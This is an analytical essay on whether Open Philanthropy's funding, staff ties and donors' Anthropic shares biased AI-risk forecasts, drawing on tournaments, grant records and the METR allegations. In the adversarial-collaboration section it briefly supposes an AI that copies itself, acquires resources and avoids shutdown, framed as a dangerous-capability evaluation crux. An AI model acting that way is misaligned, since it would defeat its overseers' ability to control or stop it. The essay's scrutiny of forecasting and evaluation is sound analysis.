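Chris Leong asked how much less worried Open Philanthropy now was. Schukraft replied that the organization had no single view and that even among the judges he would not interpret the essays "as collectively moving our views a ton". Another commenter, Shay Ben Moshe, asked whether any entry had changed a judge's estimate or clarified a disagreement, the ways to win listed in the rules. Mowshowitz asked which points the judges had found useful, saying that otherwise the entrants' and judges' work would mostly go to waste. Schukraft did not answer either question in the thread.

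His modest answer is hard to reconcile with the scoring rule, which gave two thirds of the weight to changing the judges' beliefs. Open Philanthropy had promised six prizes regardless of the results, so it could hand out all the money without anyone having changed their mind. Under the Future Fund's rules, the largest prizes would have gone publicly unclaimed if the judges hadn't been persuaded. Open Philanthropy published its judges' range of beliefs before the contest, and publishing the range again afterwards would have shown how much the essays had changed their views.

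A small change in the judges' views doesn't prove that they were closed-minded. If Yudkowsky was right that anybody could foresee which way the winners would argue, consistent judges would already have taken this into account and had little reason to change their views further.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Schukraft announced a separate $75,000 award on the same day for what he called the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's AI worldview. It went to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament, but between the tournament's end and the report's publication it recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later research.

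The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change or biological threats. They answered 59 questions about global risks in four stages, with prizes for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Most of the long-range questions could not resolve in time to pay anyone, so the organisers also rewarded people for predicting smaller events along the way and for guessing what other participants would say, as Scott Alexander explained on Astral Codex Ten.

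They aimed for agreement but didn't reach it. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that the experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause at 6% and the superforecasters at 1%. For a disaster that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. For extinction caused by AI, the experts said 3% and the superforecasters about 0.4%. The superforecasters' figure rose only to 1% when they assumed that AGI would exist by 2070. The institute asked some of them again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most kept their answers.

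Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, thought the discussion had been too thin to change minds. The organisers had spread people over dozens of questions, and he noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he met. After reading the results, Alexander lowered his estimate of the risk of extinction from AI from 33% to between 20% and 25%. He wrote that he would have lowered it further if McCluskey's account had made the sceptics' arguments sound better. Carlsmith had given much the same reason for changing his estimate only a little.

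### The adversarial collaboration

The institute's next project answered McCluskey's complaint, since it dealt only with AI and gave the two sides far more time. It was an adversarial collaboration, a study that people who disagree design together to find what evidence would move each side. Schukraft had mentioned it to Thorstad as another way Open Philanthropy was testing its views. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all experts whom Open Philanthropy's staff and other effective altruists had recommended, and Open Philanthropy paid for the study.

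The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants didn't credit the discussions for their changes. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well by the end, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the gap. Karger saw no evidence that a thousand hours would have brought the groups to agreement when fifty to a hundred had not.

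The organisers also looked for cruxes, short-range questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the long-range risk. One of the best was whether a group such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance and said such a finding would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%. The organisers expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the estimates of a typical pair. A funder that waited for such evidence before revising its budget would learn very little by 2030.

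The two groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both saw about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outdo people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work. The sceptics saw a 30% chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, and the worried group saw a 40% chance. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the world, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. That difference of four centuries would matter a great deal to a funder deciding how quickly to spend.

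Open Philanthropy's part in the recruitment matters less for the gap between the groups than for how well the study represents the worried side. The organisers chose people for their disagreement and never claimed that either group was typical. But experts whom the funder's staff recommend are likely to be people whose reasoning the staff already admire, and others might have defended the same conclusion differently. The choice of participants also helps determine which peers each person listens to, which matters because both groups said that a change of mind among their peers would be strong evidence for them.

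### How the tournament's forecasts fared

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Language models scored much higher than either group had expected on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading of long texts). According to the Longterm Wiki, whose summaries are machine-written, superforecasters had given the AI results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%.

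Superforecasters predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would cost $35 million, but a leak in 2023 had already put the cost of GPT-4 at $63 million. A participant in the thread under Yudkowsky's post noted that the superforecasters had given at least a 5% chance to an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, the year it happened. A guess in the same thread put Open Philanthropy's view at about 8%, and Yudkowsky's figure was 16%, so all three seem to have thought a win that year unlikely.

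Open Philanthropy's money can't easily explain the superforecasters' error, because the forecasters had no AI programme to protect and the funder had not paid for the tournament. McCluskey's explanation was that people who follow AI through headlines had seen decades of exaggerated promises, so they mistook the progress of 2022 for more hype. This bias involved no conflict of interest, yet it made a group with an excellent record on other subjects do worse on AI than experts who may have had more of a stake in the answer.

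The scores are less informative about the risk of catastrophe. Most superforecasters already expected AGI by 2100, so their low figures for extinction came mainly from what they thought would happen afterwards, which test scores don't measure. Alexander tried to estimate how much their forecasts should change in response to faster progress. In the year after the tournament, users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had raised their estimate of the chance that an AI disaster would kill a tenth of humanity from 6% to 15%. He calculated that if the superforecasters had raised their estimate in the same proportion, it would have reached about 5%.

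## Staff careers, personal ties and the donors' AI shares

Open Philanthropy's own staff wrote its forecasts, though contests and panels let outsiders criticise them. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky blames the people who select and reward an opinion more than the researcher who holds it. If he is right, it matters what a staff researcher would have gained or lost by concluding that AI deserved little of the funder's money. None of the four main reports reached that conclusion, so there is no direct evidence of what would have followed. The indirect evidence comes from how the researchers worked, where they went next and what their donors owned.

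### What an unwelcome answer would cost

Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy full-time in early 2019, when it was setting up the worldview investigations team. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described the team's task as investigating and documenting the beliefs behind the funder's choice of causes. He recalled an early summary of the hypotheses as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." A researcher who investigates whether AI will arrive soon can succeed by finding that it won't, whereas one who documents the reasons for expecting it soon will have little to report if there turn out to be none.

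The team did want a thoughtful reader who distrusted the funder's staff to be able to follow the argument and either accept it or say where it went wrong. It took GiveWell's public analyses of malaria nets as its model. But managers chose at least some of the questions. In *I'm never satisfied*, her 2026 essay about her career, Cotra lists "researching the stuff Open Phil told me to research" among her projects.

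The colleagues with the most to lose from a low estimate worked nearby. Cotra says the AI team had about 45 people when she left. Staff at Coefficient Giving wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they expected to direct about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money to AI in 2026.

At least one researcher, Carlsmith, did publish a lower figure than those colleagues believed, and he stayed for more than four years. A participant in the LessWrong thread remembers finding his report silly at the time, and thinks most people making AI risk grants at Open Philanthropy put the risk higher. But Carlsmith's estimate of 5% still justified a large AI programme. A staff report that put the risk at 0.1%, as the median sceptic did in the adversarial collaboration, would have been a much harder test of his colleagues' tolerance.

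Researchers also met people whose programmes competed with AI for money. Carlsmith remembers a dinner with staff who were considering a global health grant, with children's lives depending on the choice. He says it reminded him that the money spent on his own work was not going to grants like that one.

The job market for AI safety grantmakers is small. Hazell (2026) estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world do this work. Coefficient Giving presumably employs many of them, so a researcher who fell out with it but wanted to stay in the field would have few other funders to turn to.

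Cotra's departure suggests a softer pressure on staff. Her manager thought many of the AI team would worry when she left, and encouraged her to say in her goodbye message that she believed in their work. She writes that she did believe in it. The message she was tempted to send instead blamed her own failure to be useful, so she was not hiding doubts about AI. A researcher with such doubts would probably have found the request hard to refuse.

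### Where the authors went

Cotra, who wrote the funder's best-known timeline forecast, moved from research into grantmaking. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, she led the funder's technical AI safety grantmaking in 2024. She was therefore choosing grants in a programme that such forecasts helped to justify. She left around December 2025, after more than nine years, and worked on risk assessment at METR. Critics now dispute METR's independence from Moskovitz's money.

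Davidson researches risks from advanced AI at Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. He has also worked at the British government's AI Security Institute. According to Carlsmith, Davidson began a study at Open Philanthropy of how people might use AI to seize power, then joined Forethought in early 2025 and published it there.

The funder no longer pays him, but its good opinion still helps his employer. In *Forethought has room for more funding*, Forethought's leader wrote that Coefficient Giving was recommending the group to other donors, although Good Ventures had decided that the group did not fit its own preferences. Forethought also accepts donations from employees of AI companies, and its director of operations said that it watches how large a share these donations make up. Lukas Finnveden, another member of the worldview team, moved to Redwood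 Research in the summer of 2025. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan (2026), *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

Carlsmith left for Anthropic at the end of October 2025 to help write the document that sets out the character and values the company wants its AI, Claude, to have. Karnofsky explained his departure in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024). At Carnegie, a foreign policy research institute, he planned to study which AI abilities could cause a global catastrophe and how to spot them early. He later joined Anthropic too.

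The forecasts of 2020 and 2021 are unlikely to have been bids for these jobs. Anthropic only started in 2021, and somebody who spends years studying AI will probably stay in the field whoever funded the work. A researcher starting now, however, can see the route to these jobs and the higher pay they offer. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000. The fifth-highest-paid employee in Open Philanthropy's 2023 tax filing earned about $184,000, though another commenter pointed out that the filing omits staff who work for a separate company in the group.

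Shares make up a large part of pay at AI companies, and commenters in the thread debated whether Carlsmith should take them. One thought that anyone who helps to judge whether Claude is safe to develop further should not stand to lose huge sums by saying no. An Anthropic employee replied that shares distorted their judgement far less than their social surroundings, a secure and prestigious job, and the wish not to hurt people's feelings. Carlsmith accepted that the conflict was real but said he would take the shares for now, partly to donate and partly for his own security and family, and might give them up later.

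If that employee is right about what distorts people's judgement, most of those influences were also present at Open Philanthropy, where nobody received shares in an AI company as pay. In the post announcing his new job, Carlsmith still put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and said there was a serious chance that Anthropic itself would play an important part in that. He showed the post to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it.

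### What the conflict-of-interest policy covers

Open Philanthropy published a summary of its conflict-of-interest rules. The 2025 version covers only personal conflicts, in which a staff member's own interests clash, or seem to clash, with the job. It applies to all staff, with extra requirements for grant investigators, who examine possible grants.

Each investigator keeps a list of relationships and financial interests that may overlap with their grants, such as relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and mentors, and updates it at least once a year. The legal team reviews the lists, consults the leadership, draws up a shorter list of "material conflicts" and sets a remedy for each. The investigator may only have to tell the people who approve the grant, but in more serious cases an independent reviewer has to assess the grant or the investigator has to withdraw.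 The remedy depends on how strong the conflict is, how likely bias is, and whether a suitable reviewer is available. Availability matters because AI safety is a small field, and the people best able to judge a project have often worked with the applicants.

The rules also forbid staff to trade shares in companies on a restricted list. They count individual stocks, and even bets on the prediction market PredictIt, as investments that can create a conflict. Three invented cases show where the definition stops:

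- An analyst who owns shares in an AI company estimates how dangerous its products are. The policy covers this.
- An analyst's wife runs an AI company that would gain from the analyst's report. The policy covers this too.
- An analyst with no investments and no friends in the industry is about to report that the risk from AI is negligible, which would embarrass the employer and shrink the programme next door. The policy does not cover this, because the analyst has no private interest in the answer.

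The strictest checks applied to grants rather than forecasts. A staff member recommending $100,000 for a friend's project would have to disclose the friendship and might have to hand the decision to somebody else, while a researcher whose report could move a large part of the budget had only the general duty to tell the legal team about private conflicts. This is normal for such a policy, which is meant to stop staff from favouring themselves or people close to them. But it meant Open Philanthropy could follow its rules perfectly and still have the institutional conflict its critics describe.

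### Did the funder hold findings back?

The suspicion centres on Davidson's takeoff report, which pointed to earlier dates than Cotra's but came out only after ChatGPT. By then, the report's basic model had been in place for about thirteen months.

Shah doubts that Open Philanthropy held back the report, and says its worldview investigations usually took more than a year and ended with a slow round of expert review. Davidson had published two other reports in March and June 2021, so he presumably began this one around then, and taking about eighteen months would not be unusual. Shah did allow that the research team may not have controlled the decision to publish.

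His case is strong against the idea that leaders shelved a finished report and rushed it out when the mood changed, but weaker against a less deliberate delay. People tend to check a surprising result for longer than a comfortable one, and a year of extra features, feedback and tests can delay a finding that nobody has decided to suppress. Cotra had posted her report as a draft in 2020, while still revising it. If Davidson had done the same in early 2022, outsiders could have argued about faster progress for most of a year before ChatGPT.

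The best evidence against suppression is that Cotra publicly shortened her timeline in 2022, while Davidson was still working on his model. An organisation that wanted to hide short timelines would have had more reason to stop her than to stop Davidson, since a revised date is much easier to quote than a model of takeoff speeds.

The confidential talk in 2018 is harder to dismiss, but the speakers were apparently advisers, and they spoke before Carlsmith joined the new team. The participant who described the talk thought this secrecy was a significant part of how the funder formed and signalled its beliefs at the time. That account is one person's memory seven years later, and the speakers remain unnamed. If it is accurate, they kept the talk confidential because they feared publicity would speed up AI development, and the same fear could have applied to Davidson's report. A disclosure list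 would not reveal that motive, because it involves no private gain.

### Friends and family in the AI companies

Karnofsky's ties to people who build AI predate the reports. In his 2016 statement, quoted in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he named Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt as the three close friends who had advised him most on AI. Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic, which Amodei runs.

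In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed on its grant page that Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then researchers at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Under the 2025 rules, ties like these would have put an ordinary investigator on the legal team's list. But Karnofsky led the organisation, so any colleague who reviewed the grant in his place would have been reviewing a grant to an organisation where their boss's friends worked.

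Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, is now Anthropic's president. He gave their marriage as one reason to end the ambiguity about his part in funding decisions, although he stayed on the funder's board for the time being. His role in running the organisation ended in July 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*. So for about two years he helped lead a major funder of AI safety while his wife helped lead an AI company.

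The same friendships helped bring the donors to AI. A reply under Karnofsky's post, evidently by Moskovitz since it includes the phrase "Cari and I", thanked Daniela for luring Karnofsky to San Francisco for their first meeting. It added that other advisers probably wouldn't have mentioned areas like farm animal welfare and AI. By this account, the donors took up their interest in AI from Karnofsky rather than pressing it on their staff.

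### The donors' Anthropic shares

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in May 2021. A non-profit vehicle now holds the stake, and nobody outside seems to know its exact size. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites two Forbes estimates, one valuing the stake at about $500 million in November 2025 and a later one putting it at no more than 0.8% of the company. At the $965 billion valuation of Anthropic's May 2026 funding round, 0.8% would be worth about $7.7 billion, or more than seven years of AI grants at the rate expected for 2026. The stake could be worth much less. Good Ventures' latest tax filing combines its private holdings and does not name Anthropic.

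Moskovitz replies to critics that the shares are "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit", and Berger adds that they did not literally go to Coefficient Giving. Both answers address a personal conflict but leave an institutional one, because Coefficient Giving mostly directs the couple's charitable money and can recommend more grants when there is more of it. If the stake were worth $7.7 billion, a safety law that cut Anthropic's value by a tenth would cost the couple's charities about $770 million. The staff who might recommend a grant to campaign for that law own none of these shares and may never think about them, but their future budget would still shrink.

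Shares in an AI company tend to rise when AI improves faster than investors expected, so a funder that holds them has the most money if AI arrives soon. This makes them a reasonable hedge. Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, including $2 billion in AI shares. If AI advances quickly and the shares quadruple, the foundation has $16 billion when it most needs to spend. If AI stalls and the shares lose three quarters of their value, it still has $8.5 billion and more time to spend it. But the hedge also means that the foundation does best financially when the companies its grantees are supposed to scrutinise do best.

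A participant in the LessWrong thread noted that some of Open Philanthropy's advisers had also earned outsized returns from personal bets that AI would progress faster than the markets expected. Those bets are good evidence that the advisers believed what they said, but they also gave the advisers a financial stake in a question they were advising on.

Kevin Bass, who wrote the viral report that Protos covered, alleges that Moskovitz's money pays for frightening stories about AI that raise the value of his shares. Protos said it had not checked his claims. The timing of the forecasts is evidence against this explanation for them. Cotra's report came out before Anthropic existed, and Carlsmith's appeared at about the time of the funding round, so only Davidson's takeoff report clearly came after it. The content of the reports is also evidence against it, because an investor who wanted to talk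 up AI shares would be unlikely to publish a median about thirty years away.

The holdings matter more for the funder's future research. Berger expects, based on a model's projection, that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. Some of the new donors will be employees of the AI companies. According to an Anthropic employee in the thread about Carlsmith's move, the company matches share donations to charity three to one for relatively early staff, on up to half of their holding, and one to one for later staff, on up to a quarter. An early employee who gives away $1 million in shares can therefore send $4 million to charity. A forecast of slow AI progress would be bad news for such donors' wealth and would also weaken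 the case for the AI fund they might support.

Public listings would also make the financial tie easier to end, since a foundation can sell listed shares much more readily than private ones. If Moskovitz and Tuna's charities sold their shares and diversified, they would lose most of their financial interest in Anthropic's success, but they would also have less to spend if AI then advanced quickly.

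## Outside forecasters paid by the same funder

Open Philanthropy could have avoided its staff's conflicts of interest by giving its questions about AI to outsiders, but many of the outsiders best placed to answer them were its grantees. Most of the grants are public, so it is fairly easy to show who depended on the money, but much harder to show that this changed anyone's answer.

### The grant records

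The largest recipient is Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, such as the growth of the computing power that companies use to train it. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more. Nine of them, dated between June 2022 and October 2026, came from Coefficient Giving under its old or new name and total $47.8 million. The other donors with a stated amount gave about $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving supplied about 96% of the stated total. Almost half of its contribution, $22.7 million, is dated October 2026.

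Epoch also has paying clients, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the European Union's AI Office. It doesn't publish their fees, though it says most of its funding comes from grants and donations. When it considers a new partner, it asks whether it will keep full editorial control over what it publishes. It also holds some semiconductor and AI shares as part of a diversified portfolio, because it reasons that any gains would come when its work matters most. Like the donors' Anthropic shares, these gain value if AI progress is fast.

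In February 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended one of the smaller grants, $188,558, for Epoch's "worldview investigations" related to AI. Open Philanthropy used the same name for its own staff's research, so it was funding an outside group to do similar work on the same subject.

Open Philanthropy recommended $6.3 million over three years for the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute* dates the award to December 2022. Good Ventures recorded a further $10.1 million in February 2025, and Open Philanthropy recommended $1.1 million for a panel of experts who forecast AI's abilities and economic effects. Open Philanthropy did not pay for the tournament itself, but in October 2021, eight months before the tournament began, it paid for planning work by Philip Tetlock, the institute's chief scientist.

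Other forecasting companies received smaller sums. Open Philanthropy's *Hypermind* records a $147,180 contract with Hypermind, which pays crowds of forecasters to answer questions, and Good Ventures' *Hypermind* records another for $121,124. Open Philanthropy also supported tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus and paid for a forecasting test built by the company FutureSearch. Including the earlier contract for superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report, the total is about $67 million.

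| Recipient | Recorded total | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | $47.8 million | Mostly general support |
| Forecasting Research Institute | $17.5 million | Research on forecasting, much of it about catastrophic risks and AI |
| FutureSearch | $0.6 million | A test of how well language models forecast world events |
| Metaculus | $0.5 million | Tournaments between language models and human forecasters |
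| Hypermind | $0.3 million | Forecasts of AI progress |
| Good Judgment | $0.2 million | Superforecasters' reviews of Carlsmith's report |

The true figure is probably higher, because Open Philanthropy did not normally publish its contracts. A payment can easily go unnoticed, as happened with Jacob Steinhardt's forecasts. Steinhardt, one of the three friends who had advised Karnofsky on AI in 2016, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind of how well language models would do on tests such as MATH and MMLU. He later confirmed that Open Philanthropy had funded them, probably through the $147,180 contract. Someone had searched its AI grants for Steinhardt's name or his university and found nothing, apparently because the funder paid Hypermind directly.

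Steinhardt also said that without the funder's money, he would probably have used Good Judgment's superforecasters instead of Hypermind's crowd. In hindsight, he thought the crowd had not been especially good at AI questions or had not tried very hard. AI progress went far beyond the crowd's forecasts, and it also surprised the AI specialists he had consulted as a check. So the money seems to have affected the choice of forecasters more than the forecasts themselves.

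Open Philanthropy had commissioned similar forecasts from Metaculus in 2019, and 69 of the 111 questions had resolved by June 2023 (Prieto 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*). It published the analysis of the forecasters' performance on its own site. That matters little when a question has a clear answer, since anyone can check the score. With a forecast of existential catastrophe, readers have to rely much more on the people who asked, answered and interpreted the question.

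### The funder's share of the field

Nobody publishes a complete account of spending on AI safety, so Open Philanthropy's share has to be estimated. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, put the field's spending at about $400 million a year, apparently in 2024. He named the AI companies as the other main employers and funders. Open Philanthropy gave $46 million to technical AI safety research in 2024 and also paid for policy work and for training people to enter the field. If technical research was between a third and a half of its AI giving, it gave roughly $90 million to $140 million in total, or about 23% to 35% of Habryka's figure.

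Open Philanthropy's share is larger excluding the AI companies, which are hardly neutral forecasters of their own products. If the companies accounted for half of the $400 million, Open Philanthropy supplied between 46% and 69% of the rest.

These ranges are rough because Habryka's total was a passing estimate in an online discussion, and the split between types of grant and the companies' share are assumptions. The calculation also leaves out money that Open Philanthropy gave to other grantmakers, who then passed it on under their own names. Counting that money would raise Open Philanthropy's share.

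Funding may be more lopsided in 2026. Coefficient Giving's staff expected to direct about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money to AI during the year, so its share of the money outside the companies would fall below half only if all other donors together gave more than that.

### How many opinions a panel is worth

Averaging ten reviewers' estimates removes less of the error when the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. This is likely if they trained in the same place, read the same reports or adjusted their views to please the same funder.

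Statisticians have a formula for this. Suppose *n* forecasters are each wrong by about the same amount on average, and that the average correlation between their errors is *r*, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. The panel is then worth this many independent forecasters:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Averaging *n* estimates with uncorrelated errors divides the variance, a measure of how widely the errors scatter, by *n*. If each pair of errors has correlation *r*, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. Ten reviewers are then equivalent to about 3.6 independent reviewers when *r* is 0.2 and about 1.8 when it is 0.5.

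The formula also implies that a group of reviewers, however large, is never worth more than 1/r independent ones, which is five at a correlation of 0.2 and two at 0.5. Hiring more people from the same circle therefore soon adds almost nothing. Five reviewers whose errors are correlated at 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent ones. Adding five more like them would raise that to only 1.8, while adding one reviewer with unrelated errors and taking a plain average of all six would raise it to 2.25.

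Nobody knows the value of *r* for forecasts of AI catastrophe. The twelve people who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave estimates ranging from one in five million to above 77%, but this spread doesn't show that *r* was low among them. It reflects only the part of their errors that they did not share. If all twelve had overlooked the same fact, their estimates could have been just as far apart.

Some evidence from short-range questions suggests that money is only part of the problem. Steinhardt's forecasters, whom Open Philanthropy paid, underestimated how quickly AI would improve. So did the tournament's superforecasters and experts, whom Open Philanthropy did not pay. The two groups erred in the same direction without a common funder, which fits McCluskey's view that past hype had made people discount real progress. A funder that wants independent opinions therefore needs people who learned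 about AI in different ways, as well as people who don't take its money.

### Do grantees defer?

A funder's grantees may agree with it because it chose people who already shared its views, or because they changed their views after it paid them. Only the second is deference, but both make the grantees' errors more correlated with the funder's.

Open Philanthropy's staff knew the danger of researchers deferring to their funder. In the discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Shah said he had been frustrated when a staff member withheld a view from him for this reason. He had argued that CHAI's researchers had strong opinions of their own and would not adopt the funder's without question.

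The precaution could have only a limited effect, since anyone could read Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports, and Yudkowsky remembers staff pointing him to them. The two men may have met different people at different times, but an applicant could easily have learned what the funder thought.

Shah acknowledged that researchers might have conformed anyway. He compared deference to Open Philanthropy with the deference many people in Yudkowsky's community show to Yudkowsky, and thought both groups underestimate how much they defer. If he is right, a grantee's sincere report of having kept an open mind is weak evidence that they did.

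In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its annual giving, and that it didn't expect to enter new ones in the near term. Berger said his staff had wanted to explore, for example, whether digital minds could deserve moral concern, but Good Ventures would not fund that research. He apologised to the affected grantees and called relying so heavily on one funder a structural risk.

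Habryka's complaint was broader. He believed that Open Philanthropy had cut off people and organisations for their associations as well as their topics, and that others had learned to avoid saying anything that might embarrass Moskovitz. He admitted that he was partly speculating, and he is not neutral, because Lightcone had lost some of its funding. Another critic, who was more sympathetic to the funder's caution, described a culture in which people around it checked with one another before speaking about AI policy and found it easier to criticise action than inaction.

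Moskovitz appears to have accepted part of this. In the discussion of the 2024 announcement, he took Habryka's word that his decisions had made people more guarded, said he had not intended this, and offered to try to reduce the effect. In October 2025, Good Ventures became willing to consider work on digital minds again, along with a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy projects.

Almost all of this evidence is about projects and public statements. Nobody in these arguments identified a researcher who had changed a probability to keep a grant. The public complaints also show that criticism was possible, though several of the critics had already lost their funding and had less to fear. Anyone who kept quiet to protect a grant would not appear in the record.

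The funder's response to unwelcome results is a better test. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament produced estimates of AI risk far below those of Open Philanthropy's staff, and the institute received its largest grant after publishing them. Its chief executive has since said he was surprised by how few experts in AI companies and AI policy expect changes as drastic as those the AI safety community discusses. That finding came from his own grant-funded research and is unfavorable to the funder. Open Philanthropy clearly did not punish the institute for disagreeing. The disagreement was fairly easy to tolerate, however, because Carlsmith and the contest judges had changed their views little in response to the low estimates.

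### Evidence from drug trials

Medicine has much more evidence on how sponsors affect research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) is a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. It combined 75 papers comparing company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The company-funded studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked (a ratio of 1.27, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.19 to 1.37) and 34% more likely to draw a favourable overall conclusion (1.34, from 1.19 to 1.51).

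A ratio of 1.27 means that if half of the other studies favoured a product, about 64% of the company-funded ones would. The usual checks on a study's methods did not explain the difference. The company-funded studies did about as well on most of them, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who received the treatment.

The comparison with AI forecasts has limits. A drug company profits from one particular answer, and its closest equivalent is the funder's AI team rather than the funder as a whole. Companies may also pay for trials of products that already look promising, which would produce more favourable results even without any distortion. But a trial ends in measurements, while a forecast of catastrophe rests on judgement throughout, so a sponsor's wishes have more room to affect the forecast.

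The bigger obstacle is that nobody has 75 comparisons of AI forecasts with and without the funder's money. The closest available comparison is between two groups of superforecasters. Those whom Open Philanthropy paid to review Carlsmith's report put the risk from AI at 1%, and those in the tournament, which it did not pay for, put it at about 0.4%. The questions differ and some people may have answered both, so this comparison can't rule out a small effect of funding. But paying superforecasters did not bring them close to the 5% to 50% that the funder's own contest judges believed.

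### METR and the September allegations

In September 2026, an accusation against METR brought the argument about dependence to a much larger audience. METR measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and its measurements now influence many people's timelines. Shah named them as one of the two bodies of work that most affect his own estimate, along with the line of research that began with Cotra's report.

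Kevin Bass alleged that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, that both support METR, and that METR gives Anthropic curiously favourable reviews. He called for Congress to investigate. His post had nearly five million views when Protos reported on it.

Some of the links between Coefficient Giving, METR and Anthropic are on record. Moskovitz and Tuna's charities hold Anthropic shares, and Good Ventures relies on Coefficient Giving's advice. METR announced $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. Cotra joined METR after leaving Coefficient Giving. In the same month as Bass's post, Anthropic announced an eight-week agreement that gives METR access to Anthropic's employees and internal transcripts.

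The link between Coefficient Giving and METR is less clear. Protos gave no amount for any grant from Coefficient Giving to METR. Habryka had written earlier that METR was mostly avoiding Open Philanthropy's money to limit conflicts of interest, but another person in the same discussion listed METR among the funder's main technical grantees. A list of the donors behind the $71 million, with the amount from each, would settle this part of the dispute. Protos also doubled the $71 million to get an annual rate of $142 million, which is misleading if some of the commitments cover several years.

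The allegation that money made METR's reviews more favorable has no direct evidence behind it, and Protos had not evaluated it. Even a complete chain of payments would show only that the donors had an opportunity to influence METR. Showing an effect would require comparing METR's findings on Anthropic's models with its findings on other companies' models, or with other evaluators' findings on Anthropic's models.

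METR's own policy addresses a narrower worry. It takes no money from AI companies. It says that it has never received payment for an assessment that identifies a company and that it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". But the companies give it substantial free use of their models for testing. It also needs their permission to see anything private, and a company that disliked a report could decline to renew an agreement like the eight-week one. METR would still depend on Anthropic for access even if it refused every donor Bass objects to.

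If Habryka was right that METR avoided Open Philanthropy's money, its caution also hurt other organisations. He complained that METR and a related research group had absorbed a very large share of the money from elsewhere, which left other organisations more dependent on Open Philanthropy. A small field may not have enough independent money for every organisation that ought to have it.

Bass also accused the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which supports reporters who cover AI, of spreading frightening stories. Tarbell's financial tie to Coefficient Giving is better documented. The funder's records show two awards totaling $3.7 million, and Tarbell acknowledges that the funder had supplied most of its money as of 2025. Tarbell says that donors have no control over its reporting. Journalists don't usually produce forecasts, but they help decide which ones the public hears about, so the funder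 is supporting work at that stage too.

### The United Nations panel

The United Nations has set up a scientific panel on AI, a possible alternative to forecasters who depend on one foundation's grants. Its members serve in a personal capacity, but its independence is also disputed.

Tech Policy Press examined the panel's preliminary report in July 2026. The report named its funders, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the philanthropic Omidyar Network Fund, but it didn't say how much each had given or publish the panel members' own interests. Tech Policy Press objected that naming donors is only the first step in managing their influence, though it did not treat these gaps as evidence that anyone had captured the panel.

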